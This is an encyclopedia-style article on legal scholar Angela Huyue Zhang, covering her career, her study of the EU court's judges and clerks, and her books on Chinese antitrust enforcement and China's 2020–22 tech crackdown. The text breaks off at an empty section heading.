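# Angela Huyue Zhang: career and main works on Chinese antitrust, technology and AI regulation

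## Education, law practice and academic posts

Angela Huyue Zhang (张湖月) is a legal scholar who writes about how China regulates business: first through antitrust law, then through its campaign against large technology companies, and since 2023 through its rules for artificial intelligence. She is Professor of Law at the University of Southern California (USC) Gould School of Law. Oxford University Press published her two books, *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) and *High Wire* (2024).

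Journalists as well as lawyers read Zhang's work. In 2014, when Chinese antitrust investigations were alarming foreign carmakers, the Economist and the New York Times both quoted her article on the agencies behind them, according to her December 2023 CV. In *From TikTok to tech policy*, Hardesty (2026) names CNN, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post among the outlets that regularly ask for her view. She trained in Beijing and Chicago and then advised companies on competition law in Brussels and London, which helps to explain why reporters seek her out.

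Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids rival firms to form cartels, forbids powerful firms to abuse their position, and lets an authority block mergers that would harm competition. China adopted its general antitrust statute, the Anti-Monopoly Law, only in 2007, and it took effect in August 2008. Several agencies shared enforcement until 2018, when the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) took over all of it. The Chinese state owns many of the country's largest companies, which raises questions that rarely arise in America, such as whether two companies with the same state owner are competitors at all.

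### Peking, Chicago and six years of practice

Zhang grew up in what she calls a "second-tier" city in mainland China and was the first in her family to attend college. She told Hardesty that she chose law because it was competitive and respected, and only later saw it as a way to understand institutions and power. She earned her LLB at Peking University in 2004 and spent the next year as a legal assistant, first at Baker & McKenzie in Hong Kong and Beijing and then at Shearman & Sterling in Hong Kong. At Baker & McKenzie she worked on due diligence, checking the affairs of state-owned enterprises that were about to list in Hong Kong. She later wrote several articles about state-owned enterprises.

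Zhang earned a Master of Laws (2006), a JD (the standard American law degree, 2008) and a JSD (a research doctorate, 2011) at the University of Chicago. Chicago is the traditional home of law and economics, which studies legal rules through the incentives they create. Richard Posner, a founder of the field and then a federal appeals judge, supervised her dissertation, *An Economic Analysis of China's Anti-Monopoly Law*. Zhang told Ried-Gonzaga (2025), in *Angela Zhang brings her expertise in tech regulation and AI to Gould*, that she became interested in antitrust during her JD and that Posner was a strong influence. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, so it had been enforced for at most three years when she completed her doctorate.

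She was already working as a lawyer by then. From 2008 to 2010 she was an associate at Debevoise & Plimpton in New York, where she represented debtors and creditors in bankruptcy reorganisations. She joined the New York bar in 2009. She moved to antitrust at Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton in Brussels (2010 to 2011), working mainly on the clearance of international mergers, and then handled EU and Asian competition law at Herbert Smith in London (2011 to 2013). According to her university biographies, she practised for six years in Asia, the United States and Europe. The three associate posts cover about five of those years, so the sixth is presumably the year as a legal assistant.

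### King's College London and *The Faceless Court*

Zhang joined the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London in July 2013 as Lecturer in Competition Law and Trade, and became Senior Lecturer in September 2016. Her main project there was about EU judges rather than China. In 2014 she won about £10,000 from the British Academy/Leverhulme Small Research Grants for a two-year study of "The Behaviour of EU Judges". The chief result was *The Faceless Court* (2016), a long article in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law. In it, Zhang examined who the officials were, how they got the job and what they stood to gain, a method she also used to study Chinese regulators.

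The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has two main levels. The lower, the General Court, hears challenges to decisions of the European Commission, the EU's executive, including its antitrust decisions. The upper, the Court of Justice, hears appeals from the General Court on points of law and answers questions from national courts. At both levels the judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment without dissents, so outsiders cannot see how each judge voted. The court also does not publish profiles of its law clerks (*référendaires*), who summarize the case files and draft much of the text.

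Zhang studied the backgrounds and career incentives of the people inside this court, which scholars had mostly treated as a single actor pursuing European integration. She compiled the published backgrounds of the 184 people who had served as judges or advocates general (members who advise the court on cases but do not vote) up to the end of 2015. She also collected 177 clerks' LinkedIn profiles by hand, 74 of them from current clerks and 103 from former ones, and interviewed twenty past and present members and staff on condition of anonymity.

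Her argument starts with how judges are appointed. Each member state in effect picks its own judge, for a renewable six-year term and without a public hearing. More than 65% of the members had worked in government, and only 53% had been judges in a national court. An expert panel has vetted candidates since 2010, but its opinions are not binding. By December 2013 it had given unfavourable opinions on seven of 32 new candidates.

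An ordinary judge of the Court of Justice earned about €250,000 a year before tax, plus a residence allowance. Adjusted for the cost of living, that was 5.3 times the salary of a supreme court judge in Lithuania and 4.1 times that of one in Bulgaria, but only 1.1 times the British figure. Zhang draws on the economics of judicial pay to argue that, when selection is crude, a post that means a pay cut tends to attract people who care about judging, while one that brings a large rise also attracts people who want leisure or status. A large rise also gives governments a valuable favour to grant.

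Short terms add to the problem. Over 42% of the members served six years or less, and a new judge needs a year or two to learn the court's procedures. Some also struggle with French, the language of deliberation. These judges rely on their clerks. The current clerks in the sample had served more than seven years on average, and 31% had served more than ten. One had been there for over 26 years, longer than any judge in the court's history.

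The clerks also tend to know each other. Zhang mapped which clerks had been classmates or colleagues, and 117 of the 177 fell into one dense cluster. Many had come from the Commission, which was a party in over half of all the court's cases since its foundation. Among current clerks, 30% at the General Court had worked at the Commission, compared with 7% at the Court of Justice. Clerks had to tell the judge about earlier work on the same case, and the judge decided whether it mattered.

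The figures on careers are solid for what they cover, and Zhang acknowledges their gaps. LinkedIn over-represents people in private practice, and the sample included no French administrative judges, although her interviewees said that they made up a sizeable share of the clerks. Her most serious charge, that some judges are not up to the job and their clerks dominate them, rests on six anonymous interviews and economic theory, as she had no measure of the judges' work. Zhang also takes the fact that clerks in Luxembourg, unlike American ones, arrive with years of experience as a sign that EU judges rely on them more. This inference looks weak because she also reports that a judge pays nothing extra for a senior clerk, which alone could explain the preference for experienced clerks.

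Zhang offers a single case on the ban on dissents. In 2004 Bo Vesterdorf, then president of the General Court, found that some of Microsoft's arguments against a Commission antitrust decision could not be dismissed at first sight. In 2007 the court, with Vesterdorf presiding, firmly rejected them. He left soon afterwards and gave a lecture in which he regretted that nobody had appealed and went through the points on which the judgment had stretched earlier case law. Zhang concludes that the other judges had probably outvoted him. That is a fair guess, but a page or two later she treats it as a textbook example of suppressed disagreement, which the lecture cannot prove.

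The article's last argument concerns the two levels of the court. Judges at the General Court who care about competition law would like to test the Commission's economics more closely, but the Court of Justice has rebuked them for it in cases including *Impala*, *GlaxoSmithKline* and *Alrosa*. The Court of Justice could change the law, but Zhang argues that its members lack the incentive because they find competition appeals laborious and dull and don't want to invite more. Her own counts support this argument only in part. Appeals made up 19% of all the court's cases from 2005 to 2014 but 14% of those before its largest panels, which suggests that they carry less weight. Within competition law there is almost no difference, as appeals made up 74% of cases overall and 73% of those before the largest panels.

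Zhang proposed a common EU policy for appointments, longer non-renewable terms, English in place of French, open recruitment of clerks, and a review of the practice of lending Commission officials to the court. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court held that the Luxembourg court had exceeded its powers in a case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. Zhang responded by restating her findings in a Verfassungsblog post, *The Faceless Court* (2020), and wrote that her proposals had "fallen on deaf ears".

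The replies under that post contain some of the better objections. Chiara Zilioli answered that French is not the court's only working language and that the vetting panel checks every candidate. Jacques Ziller found the original article interesting but thought it needed comparison, because many supreme and constitutional courts would look worse on the same criteria, starting with the German one, whose judges are chosen by the two chambers of parliament. Ziller also doubted that legal English is any easier for a foreigner than legal French. Another commenter replied that far more lawyers in Europe know legal English. I think Ziller's first point is the strongest objection if the aim is to judge the court's legitimacy, since the article's comparisons are mostly with American judges and clerks. It is a weaker objection to the description of how the court works.

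*The faceless court?* (2023), an article in the Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law, disputes Zhang's description of the court as faceless, noting that individual members become visible, for example as presidents, as advocates general, at public hearings and in their academic writing. In a study reported in LSE's *Does ideology influence decision making by EU judges* (2021), experts rated former civil servants on the General Court as more favourable to regulation than judges from private practice, which fits Zhang's premise that a judge's earlier career matters. Zhang followed up her own work with a statistical test, published in 2018 with Jingchen Liu and Nuno Garoupa. They found that the General Court sided with the Commission more often when the judge in charge of drafting came from a country whose administrative law has a strong French influence.

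### Hong Kong

In July 2017 Zhang moved to the University of Hong Kong, where she was Associate Professor of Law with tenure until 2024. Her CV lists the King's post as running until June 2019, an unexplained overlap of almost two years. The Asia Global Institute, a Hong Kong research body that made her a senior fellow, says she taught at King's for four years, which suggests she did move in 2017.

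She also directed the university's Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law. According to the University of Hong Kong (2022), the law faculty set up the centre in 2009, and it runs conferences and public lectures meant to deepen understanding of Chinese law and maintain dialogue between Chinese and Western lawyers. Her starting date as director is uncertain, but Bruegel's *Angela Huyue Zhang*, a biography on the Brussels think tank's website, already listed her as director in March 2021. By July 2024, the University of Hong Kong's *Media Contact Directory* listed Xia Ying as director.

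On 17 June 2023, during her time at the centre, Zhang chaired a day-long conference, *Regulating Chinese Online Platforms* (2023), held mostly in Mandarin. Its five panels covered Chinese platforms abroad, antitrust, platform workers' rights, cross-border data transfers, and data protection, including new rules for generative AI. Wang Xiaoye, who had lectured on antitrust to the Standing Committee of China's national legislature before the Anti-Monopoly Law existed, gave the opening keynote. The other speakers included Xue Qiang, a partner at the law firm Jones Day who had helped draft that law and had worked for the authorities that enforced it, as well as lawyers from Alibaba and Tencent and American specialists from Yale and Stanford. Such contacts are useful to a scholar studying a bureaucracy that rarely explains itself, though they also have their own positions to defend.

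Two grants from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council paid for much of her research. The first, HK$637,440 (about US$81,000) in 2018, funded a three-year project, "Antitrust and the Rise of China: An Institutional Analysis", on the theme of her first book. The second, HK$656,825 (about US$84,000) in 2021, funded "Decentralizing Platform Governance: Innovations from China". Her teaching also moved from competition law to online platforms and data privacy.

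### New York and Los Angeles

Zhang spent the fall of 2023 at New York University as Global Professor of Law. She taught a seminar on Chinese law and its effects on the world economy, and she and Thomas Streinz and Joseph Weiler taught a colloquium on the regulation of digital corporations. In 2024 she joined USC as a tenured full professor.

Explaining the move, Zhang told Hardesty, "I came for the people," and praised the faculty as sharp and kind. She told Ried-Gonzaga that she hoped to be a "cultural carrier" there, drawing on her experience of living and working in China, the United States and Europe to help people talk about the tensions between them. In spring 2025 she began teaching two new courses, one on AI regulation, which drew about 25 students, and one on the law and economics of US–China relations. In spring 2026 she added a third, on global data privacy, with Susan Rohol,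 a partner at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher.

In December 2023, Zhang's CV still listed "Competition & Trade" among her research fields. By September 2024, she had replaced the list with AI regulation, Chinese and American national security, and Chinese political economy. She also writes a regular column for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. She regards this as part of her job, and told Hardesty that scholarship is "a product that needs distribution". Her current project, with S. Alex Yang of London Business School, compares the Chinese state to a platform company. She discussed it in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in 2026, after speaking at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Dalian.

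### Honours

Zhang won most of her prizes for single articles, most of them about Chinese antitrust. She has four times won a Concurrences Antitrust Writing Award. These awards are given each year to the best antitrust articles published worldwide, in categories by region and subject.

| Year | Honour | Work or record rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Concurrences award, best Asian antitrust academic article | "Bureaucratic Politics and China's Anti-Monopoly Law" (2014) |
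| 2018 | Concurrences award, best Asian antitrust academic article | "The Antitrust Paradox of China Inc." (2017) |
| 2019 | Concurrences award, best Asian antitrust academic article | "The Role of Media in Antitrust" (2018) |
| 2019 | Concurrences award, best academic article on procedure | "Strategic Public Shaming" (2019) |
| 2019, 2022 | University of Hong Kong Faculty Research Output Prize | Published research |
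| 2021 | ProMarket, Best Political Economy Books of the Year | *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* |
| 2021–22 | University of Hong Kong Outstanding Young Researcher Award | Research by a younger scholar |
| 2023 | First prize, best paper, Chinese Scholars Association for Management Science and Engineering (CSAMSE) | Study of crowd-judging on platforms, with Alan Kwan and S. Alex Yang |

The honour from ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, is a place on an annual list of recommended books. Unlike the other honours, the CSAMSE prize comes from management scholars, for a statistical study of how users of an online platform vote on disputes.

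It is less clear whether *High Wire* has won a prize. The Innovator calls both of Zhang's books award-winning but names no prize for *High Wire*. Her CV and the USC Gould School of Law's profile, *Angela Zhang*, both from September 2024, six months after the book came out, mention only its press coverage. Hardesty, writing in January 2026, mentions reviews but no prizes. The latest honour with a name and a date is therefore the CSAMSE prize of 2023.

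## The first book: Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism

In her first book, *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), Zhang argues that China is an exception in antitrust in two ways. Chinese officials enforce the law with almost no check from the courts, and foreign authorities struggle to apply their own antitrust law to Chinese companies because they cannot tell how far the Chinese state directs those companies. In a summary for the blog Chillin'Competition, Zhang (2021) traces both to the country's political and economic institutions. She adds that the two affect each other, since Beijing can use its antitrust law to respond to American action against Chinese companies.

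### Three agencies with older jobs

For the first ten years, three agencies shared enforcement. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) reviewed mergers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handled price-related conduct, such as price-fixing, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC) handled other anticompetitive conduct.

Each agency also had an older and larger job, as Zhang explained in an interview with Marquis, *Angela Zhang on why the West should pay more attention to Chinese antitrust law*. MOFCOM was fairly liberal because it existed to promote trade. The SAIC ranked lower and mainly handled company registration and trademarks. The NDRC, formerly the state planning commission, was used to intervening.

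Zhang thinks these histories explain cases that look odd to a Western antitrust lawyer. The NDRC's price officials had lost much of their power, and in a Q&A on OUPblog she says they saw the new law as a way to regain it. They targeted strategic sectors and everyday consumer goods, and they pushed companies to cut prices, as they had done in their old role. MOFCOM, by contrast, had to get sector regulators, industrial planners and sometimes local governments to agree on each merger.

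She set out the core of this argument in "Bureaucratic Politics and China's Anti-Monopoly Law" (2014). According to King's College London's *Bureaucratic Politics & Competition Law in China*, she found that outcomes came largely from struggles between agencies, whose officials judged antitrust questions by the effect on their own stature and power. The usual view was instead that Chinese policymakers pursued a single national interest.

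One of her main examples is the NDRC's investigation of China Telecom and China Unicom, two large telecom companies owned by the central government. The NDRC suspected them of charging rival internet providers discriminatory prices. The state assets regulator, SASAC, worried about losses to the state, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology thought the NDRC was intruding on its jurisdiction. After six months of argument behind closed doors, an NDRC official announced the investigation on CCTV, the state broadcaster, in November 2011 and mentioned fines of up to RMB 8 billion. The ministry hit back through an affiliated newspaper. Zhang recalled in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism, With Dr. Angela Zhang*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank ITIF, that Chinese media called this a "fight among the gods". The companies offered concessions, and the NDRC suspended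 the case without a fine.

Courts rarely settle these disputes because companies rarely sue. Zhang told ProMarket (2021) that some companies could win, and that regulators fear a challenge because it makes them look bad. But a large company expects to deal with the same ministry for years, and many successful companies have grown up in legal grey areas, where an offended official can easily find something wrong. A 2014 reform made it easier to sue the government, and lawsuits increased, but she told Marquis that it had not changed the balance of power for large companies. The exceptions she has seen are a few Chinese companies that appealed because they could not survive the fine.

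When SAMR absorbed the three antitrust teams in 2018, the NDRC lost its role. Zhang welcomed this as a move towards more professional enforcement, with fewer disputes between agencies.

### Public shaming

The telecom announcement was unusual because the NDRC kept most of its investigations quiet. In *Strategic Public Shaming*, Zhang (2019) examined why the agency publicised some investigations and hid others, and how much the publicity harmed the companies.

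She selected the investigations that the NDRC had closed by the end of 2015 and that involved listed companies. This left ten investigations and 95 companies. For each investigation, she searched a database of 110 mainland newspapers and the search engine Baidu to find out who had released the news first. She also conducted anonymous interviews with officials, lawyers and scholars.

In most of the cases, the NDRC either confirmed what companies had already disclosed or published nothing until it had reached a decision. It announced one decision more than nine months late. A decision against the liquor maker Maotai, a state-owned champion of Guizhou province, appeared on a local government website and disappeared overnight. Officials also told Zhang about cases that the bureaucracy had settled internally, including one on suspected price-fixing by five state-owned airlines.

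The NDRC took only three cases to CCTV or the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, before it had reached a decision. These were against the two telecom companies, a group of Shanghai gold retailers and, in July 2013, makers of infant formula. The NDRC had met strong resistance in all three.

The infant-formula case is the most informative because eight companies in one investigation received different amounts of publicity. The NDRC suspected them of dictating what shops charged for their products. CCTV named only Biostime, which an NDRC official said had defended itself hardest. The next day the *People's Daily* named four others as well.

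Zhang measured the damage with an event study, a standard method in finance. It starts from a company's normal relation to the market, which she estimated over 120 trading days that ended about a month before the announcement:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the market index. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this equation predicts. The table shows the total abnormal return over three trading days, from the day before the announcement to the day after. The figures for Dumex and Wyeth use the shares of their parent companies, Danone and Nestlé.

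| Company | Named by | Fine (% of relevant revenue) | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostime | CCTV, *People's Daily* | 6% | −22% |
| Mead Johnson | *People's Daily* | 4% | −5% |
| Abbott | *People's Daily* | 3% | −2% |
| Dumex | *People's Daily* | 3% | −1% |
| Wyeth | *People's Daily* | 0 | 0 |
| Fonterra | Neither | 3% | 0 |
| Beingmate | Neither | 0 | +11% |
| Meiji | Neither | 0 | 0 |

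Only the figures for Biostime, Mead Johnson and Beingmate are statistically significant, and Mead Johnson's only at the 10% level. Abbott, Danone and Nestlé earned 5–7% of their revenue in China, so their share prices were unlikely to move much. Shares in Beingmate, a Chinese company much like Biostime, probably rose because investors did not yet know that the NDRC was investigating it too.

Biostime lost about RMB 4.39 billion in market value, 27 times its eventual fine. Mead Johnson lost 24 times its fine, and two gold retailers lost 80 and 114 times theirs. When the NDRC announced Biostime's fine, the company's shares rose 7%. Zhang told ProMarket she was surprised to find that some companies were happy to be fined because the decision ended the uncertainty.

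The figure of 27 should be read with care because Biostime had already disclosed the investigation, and 9 of the 22 percentage points came on the last trading day before the broadcast. But the three-day window also ends just before the worst day, when the share price fell another 19%. Over the first three trading days after the broadcast, the abnormal return was about −32%, so the broadcast may have hurt Biostime more than Zhang's headline figure suggests.

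Her claim that the NDRC used publicity to punish defiance is less well supported. In the formula case, it rests mainly on one official's account, and the table only roughly supports it. The *People's Daily* named Wyeth, which volunteered evidence and paid no fine, but not Fonterra, which was fined 3%. Zhang also acknowledges that she cannot separate damage to reputation from investors' fear of fines and price cuts.

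Companies seem to have learned from the early cases, which lawyers told Zhang they used to warn clients against a vigorous defence. When NDRC offices investigated carmakers in 2014 and 2015, the companies admitted guilt at once and cut the price of spare parts before any decision. The NDRC did not use the tactic again in the period she studied, perhaps because it no longer needed to or because Xu Kunlin, the media-minded head of its antitrust bureau, left in early 2015. SAMR revived the tactic against Alibaba in December 2020.

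### One company or many

Foreign authorities face a different problem. They must decide which Chinese companies to treat as a single company. In 2015 the French power company EDF agreed to bring China General Nuclear Power (CGN) into three planned nuclear plants in Britain, at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell. The European Commission reviews a deal like this if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover of more than €250 million in the EU. EDF easily met the EU threshold but CGN did not, so the two companies argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction.

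The European Commission's decision in *Case M.7850* (2016) depended on whose sales counted as CGN's. SASAC owned 90% of CGN. Under EU law, two state-owned enterprises count as separate only if each can make decisions independently of the state. CGN cited a Chinese statute that separates government from business and said it shared no directors with SASAC. The Commission replied that SASAC appointed senior managers, received annual investment plans and could interfere with strategic investments. It also cited an alliance that CGN and other nuclear companies had formed in 2014, at the government's direction, to avoid "unseemly competition in export markets". The Commission decided to combine the turnover of all the energy companies under SASAC.

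| Test | CGN alone | CGN with SASAC's other energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion | Yes (EDF alone had €72.9 billion) | Yes |
| EDF's EU turnover above €250 million | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese side's EU turnover above €250 million | No | Yes (ChemChina alone is enough) |
| Commission can review the deal | No | Yes |

The Commission then cleared the deal because it found no competition problem, whichever companies it counted. The law firm Gide's *EU Extends Merger Control Requirement for Chinese SOEs* (2016) pointed out that the Commission had left open which companies to count in earlier cases. The new approach could bring other Chinese buyers with little business in Europe under EU merger control.

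In *The Antitrust Paradox of China, Inc*, Zhang argues that a yes-or-no test of this kind is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because ownership is a poor guide to coordination. SASAC had about 800 employees to oversee 96 of the country's largest companies, she told ITIF, and it mostly set general guidelines and controlled profits. The test also misses some deals because EU merger review covers only purchases that confer control, and a state-owned enterprise can buy a minority stake or buy through a company that it influences but does not formally control. Zhang would rather ask how much state ownership weakens competition, and leave other worries about Chinese takeovers to investment review, in which governments screen foreign purchases for security.

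The decision supports part of her complaint. The Commission did look beyond ownership, but its concrete evidence of coordination concerned nuclear companies, while the decisive turnover belonged to ChemChina, which counted as an energy company because it refined oil. *The State's Invisible Hand*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, shares the criticism made in *The Antitrust Paradox* and finds an "ownership bias" in the Commission's decisions on Chinese state-owned enterprises. Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* also points out that if these enterprises are one company, a cartel among them might fall outside EU competition law, because a company cannot collude with itself.

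However, Zhang's alternative is harder to apply when the Commission is deciding whether it may review a deal. It must decide this before it can study the deal's effects, and a turnover test is useful because it is quick. Her approach better suits the later stage, when the Commission asks whether the merger would harm competition.

American courts faced the same uncertainty in a case about vitamin C. Buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices, and the manufacturers said their government had ordered them to. Zhang told Marquis that a trade complaint against China would need proof of such an order, while the antitrust suit could succeed only if there was no such order. She thinks judges should defer to the executive branch, which can weigh trade policy against antitrust.

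### Antitrust as an answer to sanctions

The last part of the book deals with retaliation. Chinese merger law applies to foreign companies that sell in China, so a merger between two of them may need Chinese clearance. Zhang considers merger review a more precise weapon than the broad countermeasures China drew up during the trade war but seldom used for fear of a backlash. Officials do not have to forbid a merger, because a long enough delay can make the companies abandon it.

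Her standard example is the American chip company Qualcomm, which abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after Chinese clearance did not arrive in time. The case showed that Chinese officials can stop a merger between two foreign companies by doing nothing. It is harder to say whether they meant it as retaliation. The NDRC had pursued Qualcomm for abuse of dominance years before the trade war, so officials had an ordinary antitrust reason to scrutinize the deal. Under Zhang's own account of merger review, many ministries have a say, so delays would be expected even without an order from above. Intel's bid for the Israeli chipmaker Tower later failed in the same way, which makes coincidence less likely but does not clarify the officials' motive.

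In the book's press release, Vesto PR's *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), Zhang predicts that China will use this weapon sparingly, waging at most a "limited war", because it needs American investment and needs American companies to lobby Washington against harsher measures. She describes companies on both sides as hostages and concludes that the West should keep welcoming Chinese investment because it provides leverage. This is in slight tension with her advice that the EU handle Chinese takeovers through investment review, which can block them.

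Events in 2025 support the claim that China uses antitrust as a trade weapon. SAMR announced an investigation of Google on 4 February, the day new American tariffs took effect. In September, during trade talks in Madrid, it published a preliminary finding that the chipmaker Nvidia had broken the Anti-Monopoly Law, and in October it opened a case against Qualcomm. Soon afterwards Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce, and the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. Zhang had told ProMarket in 2021 that SAMR "thinks twice" about large cases against American companies when relations are tense. In 2025, by contrast, tension seems to have led to the cases, although the truce fits her idea of a limited war.

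### Reviews and the charge of bias

In a review of *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*, Kang praises the book's "unparalleled insight" into Chinese governance. Kang practises trade and antitrust law in Seoul and, as someone caught between China and the United States, most values the advice to keep their conflict limited. Kang also takes Zhang to say that China has weaponised the law to protect its large technology companies at home from American rivals, which is blunter than anything she says in her interviews. Levin, in another review, sees in the book the tension between a powerful Chinese state and the Western liberal democratic order. Zhang, however, told ProMarket that none of the tensions are ideological and that all of them come from institutions.

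The most serious challenge to her account predates the book. *Curbing the Abuses of China's Anti-Monopoly Law* (Epstein, 2014) took up complaints from Europe and America that enforcement was systematically biased. In one example, from the US Chamber of Commerce, Chinese authorities capped the licence fees Microsoft could charge Chinese handset makers after it bought Nokia's phone business. The Chamber said the cap was based on a speculative fear that Microsoft would abuse its patents.

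Zhang answers that the agencies do not set out to target foreigners. A small antitrust bureau struggles against state-owned enterprises, which have allies in other ministries. For years it also left China's large technology companies alone, because the central government wanted regulators to tolerate them. That left foreign companies, she told ITIF, though she added that discrimination claims are hard to verify when so few cases reach court. *Strategic Public Shaming* offers some support for her view, since two of its three shaming cases involved state-owned enterprises.

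This works better as an explanation than as a defence. A foreign company fined because its Chinese rivals have protectors is still at a disadvantage, even if nobody planned it. Tolerance of domestic technology companies was also a deliberate national policy, so at least part of the imbalance came from the top leadership. The outcomes of the telecom, airline and Maotai cases suggest that state-owned enterprises could often avoid a fine, or at least the publicity, even when the NDRC was willing to pursue them.

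## The second book: High Wire

In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang asks why China turned against its most successful technology companies in late 2020 and relented in 2022. The tech crackdown lasted about eighteen months and mostly targeted platforms, online businesses that connect groups of users such as buyers and sellers. The government had encouraged these platforms for years.

*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022), a long article in the Harvard International Law Journal, gave a first answer while the crackdown was still recent. It introduced her HAPPY model, in which decisions are hierarchical, leaders adaptable, regulators parochial and companies pliant, while the public has to "yelp" to be heard. Zhang started the book in early 2022, after the government had signalled that it was easing off, so she could follow the cycle to its end.

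Zhang later became more critical of the campaign. In the article, she thought it had restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation and had given Beijing leverage to steer companies towards advanced technology. In a June 2024 interview, *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix 2024), she said it had probably widened the gap between Chinese and American technology companies, because investors had pulled back and entrepreneurs had become discouraged.

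### The dynamic pyramid model

Yan (2025) explains in a review of *High Wire* that the title comes from the political scientist Andrew Nathan, who compared an authoritarian regime to acrobats on a high wire. Zhang imagines the acrobats as a human pyramid. The Communist Party's top leaders are at the apex, followed by the regulators, the companies, and, at the bottom, the consumers, merchants and workers who use the platforms. She calls her account the dynamic pyramid model and describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical in structure, volatile in process and fragile in outcome.

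Officials answer to the leaders above them in the hierarchy, so punishing an industry those leaders favour is risky and brings little reward. In 2015 the government adopted Internet Plus, a plan to upgrade traditional industries with online technology. Zhang told The Wire China that Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, had first proposed it. For the next five years regulators mostly left the platforms alone. Once the leaders call for action, however, officials risk more by holding back. They want to show loyalty and to stop rival agencies from taking over their jurisdiction, as in the disputes described in Zhang's first book. Because courts rarely restrain the agencies and companies rarely resist, enforcement goes from too lax to too harsh.

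The volatility arises because information reaches top leaders slowly. They are generalists who rely on regulators to report problems, and regulators have reasons to keep quiet about problems in an industry the leaders like. The anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 made officials even more afraid of mistakes, and censorship muffles public complaints. The leaders therefore tend to learn of a problem when it is already a crisis. They are also slow to learn of the damage done by a crackdown, so the campaign runs on too long and then stops suddenly. In the United States, courts slow such swings. Zhang points out that in June 2021 a federal judge threw out antitrust suits against Facebook despite strong public pressure to act.

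These swings make the outcome fragile. Investors cannot tell how far a campaign will go, so they sell, and even a well-founded rule can do great damage. The effect outlasts the campaign. When regulators published draft rules on video games in December 2023, the market reacted badly, even though lawyers had already seen earlier drafts and no wider campaign was under way. Zhang told The Wire China that any agency now had to be "extremely cautious".

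That caution leads regulators to do too little again, so problems build up until the next crisis prompts another campaign. The political scientist Yukyung Yeo, in a review of *High Wire* for Pacific Affairs, describes the cycle differently, with lost confidence becoming a justification for more intervention by the party-state. The easing of 2022 and 2023 better fits Zhang's version, which implies a lull just after a crackdown, than Yeo's, which implies further intervention.

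### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group is the financial affiliate of Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company. Jack Ma founded Alibaba and controlled Ant. In 2020 Ant was preparing the world's largest initial public offering, valuing the company at an estimated $320 billion, more than JP Morgan. Nearly 90% of Ant's revenue came from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company. This helped it avoid the rules for banks and get a higher price for its shares, since investors paid about four times as much for each dollar of profit at a technology company as at a bank.

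The People's Bank of China, the central bank, had been trying to bring Ant under stricter rules since 2018. It would have to help clean up if a large lender failed, and it had recently dealt with the collapse of Baoshang Bank, which belonged to an opaque private conglomerate. It was most worried about Ant's lending business. Ant found the borrowers, but partner banks supplied almost 98% of the money, so Ant had only about 2 yuan at risk on a loan of 100 yuan. The draft rules of November 2020 would have raised that to at least 30 yuan, making fast growth much more expensive.

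Zhang reconstructs the sequence of events mainly from official announcements and press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Ma tells a Shanghai conference that Chinese banks have a "pawn shop" mentality |
| 31 October | A committee under Vice Premier Liu He decides that similar financial businesses should face the same rules |
| 2 November | Four financial regulators summon Ma and publish the draft lending rules |
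| 3 November | The Shanghai Stock Exchange halts Ant's offering, two days before trading was due to start |
| 11 December | The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, makes stronger antitrust enforcement a priority |
| 24 December | SAMR announces an investigation of Alibaba |
| 10 April 2021 | SAMR fines Alibaba almost $2.8 billion |

The Alibaba case concerned a practice known as "choose one from two", in which a platform forces merchants to stay off rival platforms. JD.com, a competitor, had accused Alibaba of it in 2015, but regulators did not pursue the matter for five years. Once they did, they finished the case in under four months.

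SAMR's announcement in December was a single sentence on its website. Zhang told Hendrix that Alibaba's shares then fell by more than 13% and lost over $100 billion in value. When the fine came, the shares rose by about 7%. The initial loss was more than 35 times the fine, compared with the 27 times she had calculated for the formula maker Biostime.

For Zhang, this shows that the market reaction was the main punishment. It came before SAMR had proved anything, and a court that overturned a fine could not restore the share price. The law gave SAMR weaker tools. It could fine Alibaba, confiscate illegal gains and order it to stop the illegal conduct, but could not break the company up. As with Biostime, the fine came as a relief to investors.

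Zhang thinks SAMR inflicted the damage on purpose, because it had never before announced an investigation by surprise in this way. That is plausible but hard to prove. The $100 billion also reflects more than the antitrust case, because seven weeks after Ant's cancelled offering, investors were asking whether Ma's whole business empire was in trouble. Zhang's larger figure, that Alibaba lost over 75% of its market value during the crackdown, is an even weaker measure of what Chinese regulators did. Analysts writing for ChinaFile pointed out that American regulators were pressuring Chinese platforms at the same time by threatening forced delistings.

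The Ant case also fits the theory of slow information less neatly than the Alibaba case does. According to Zhang, regulators reported the full problem to the top leaders only after Ma's speech. But the central bank had been drafting rules for companies like Ant since 2018, and Liu He's committee had existed since 2017 to coordinate financial regulators. So at least one senior leader was well placed to know about the problem before the speech. The speech may have changed how much the leaders cared about it more than it changed what they knew.

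### Antitrust, data and labour

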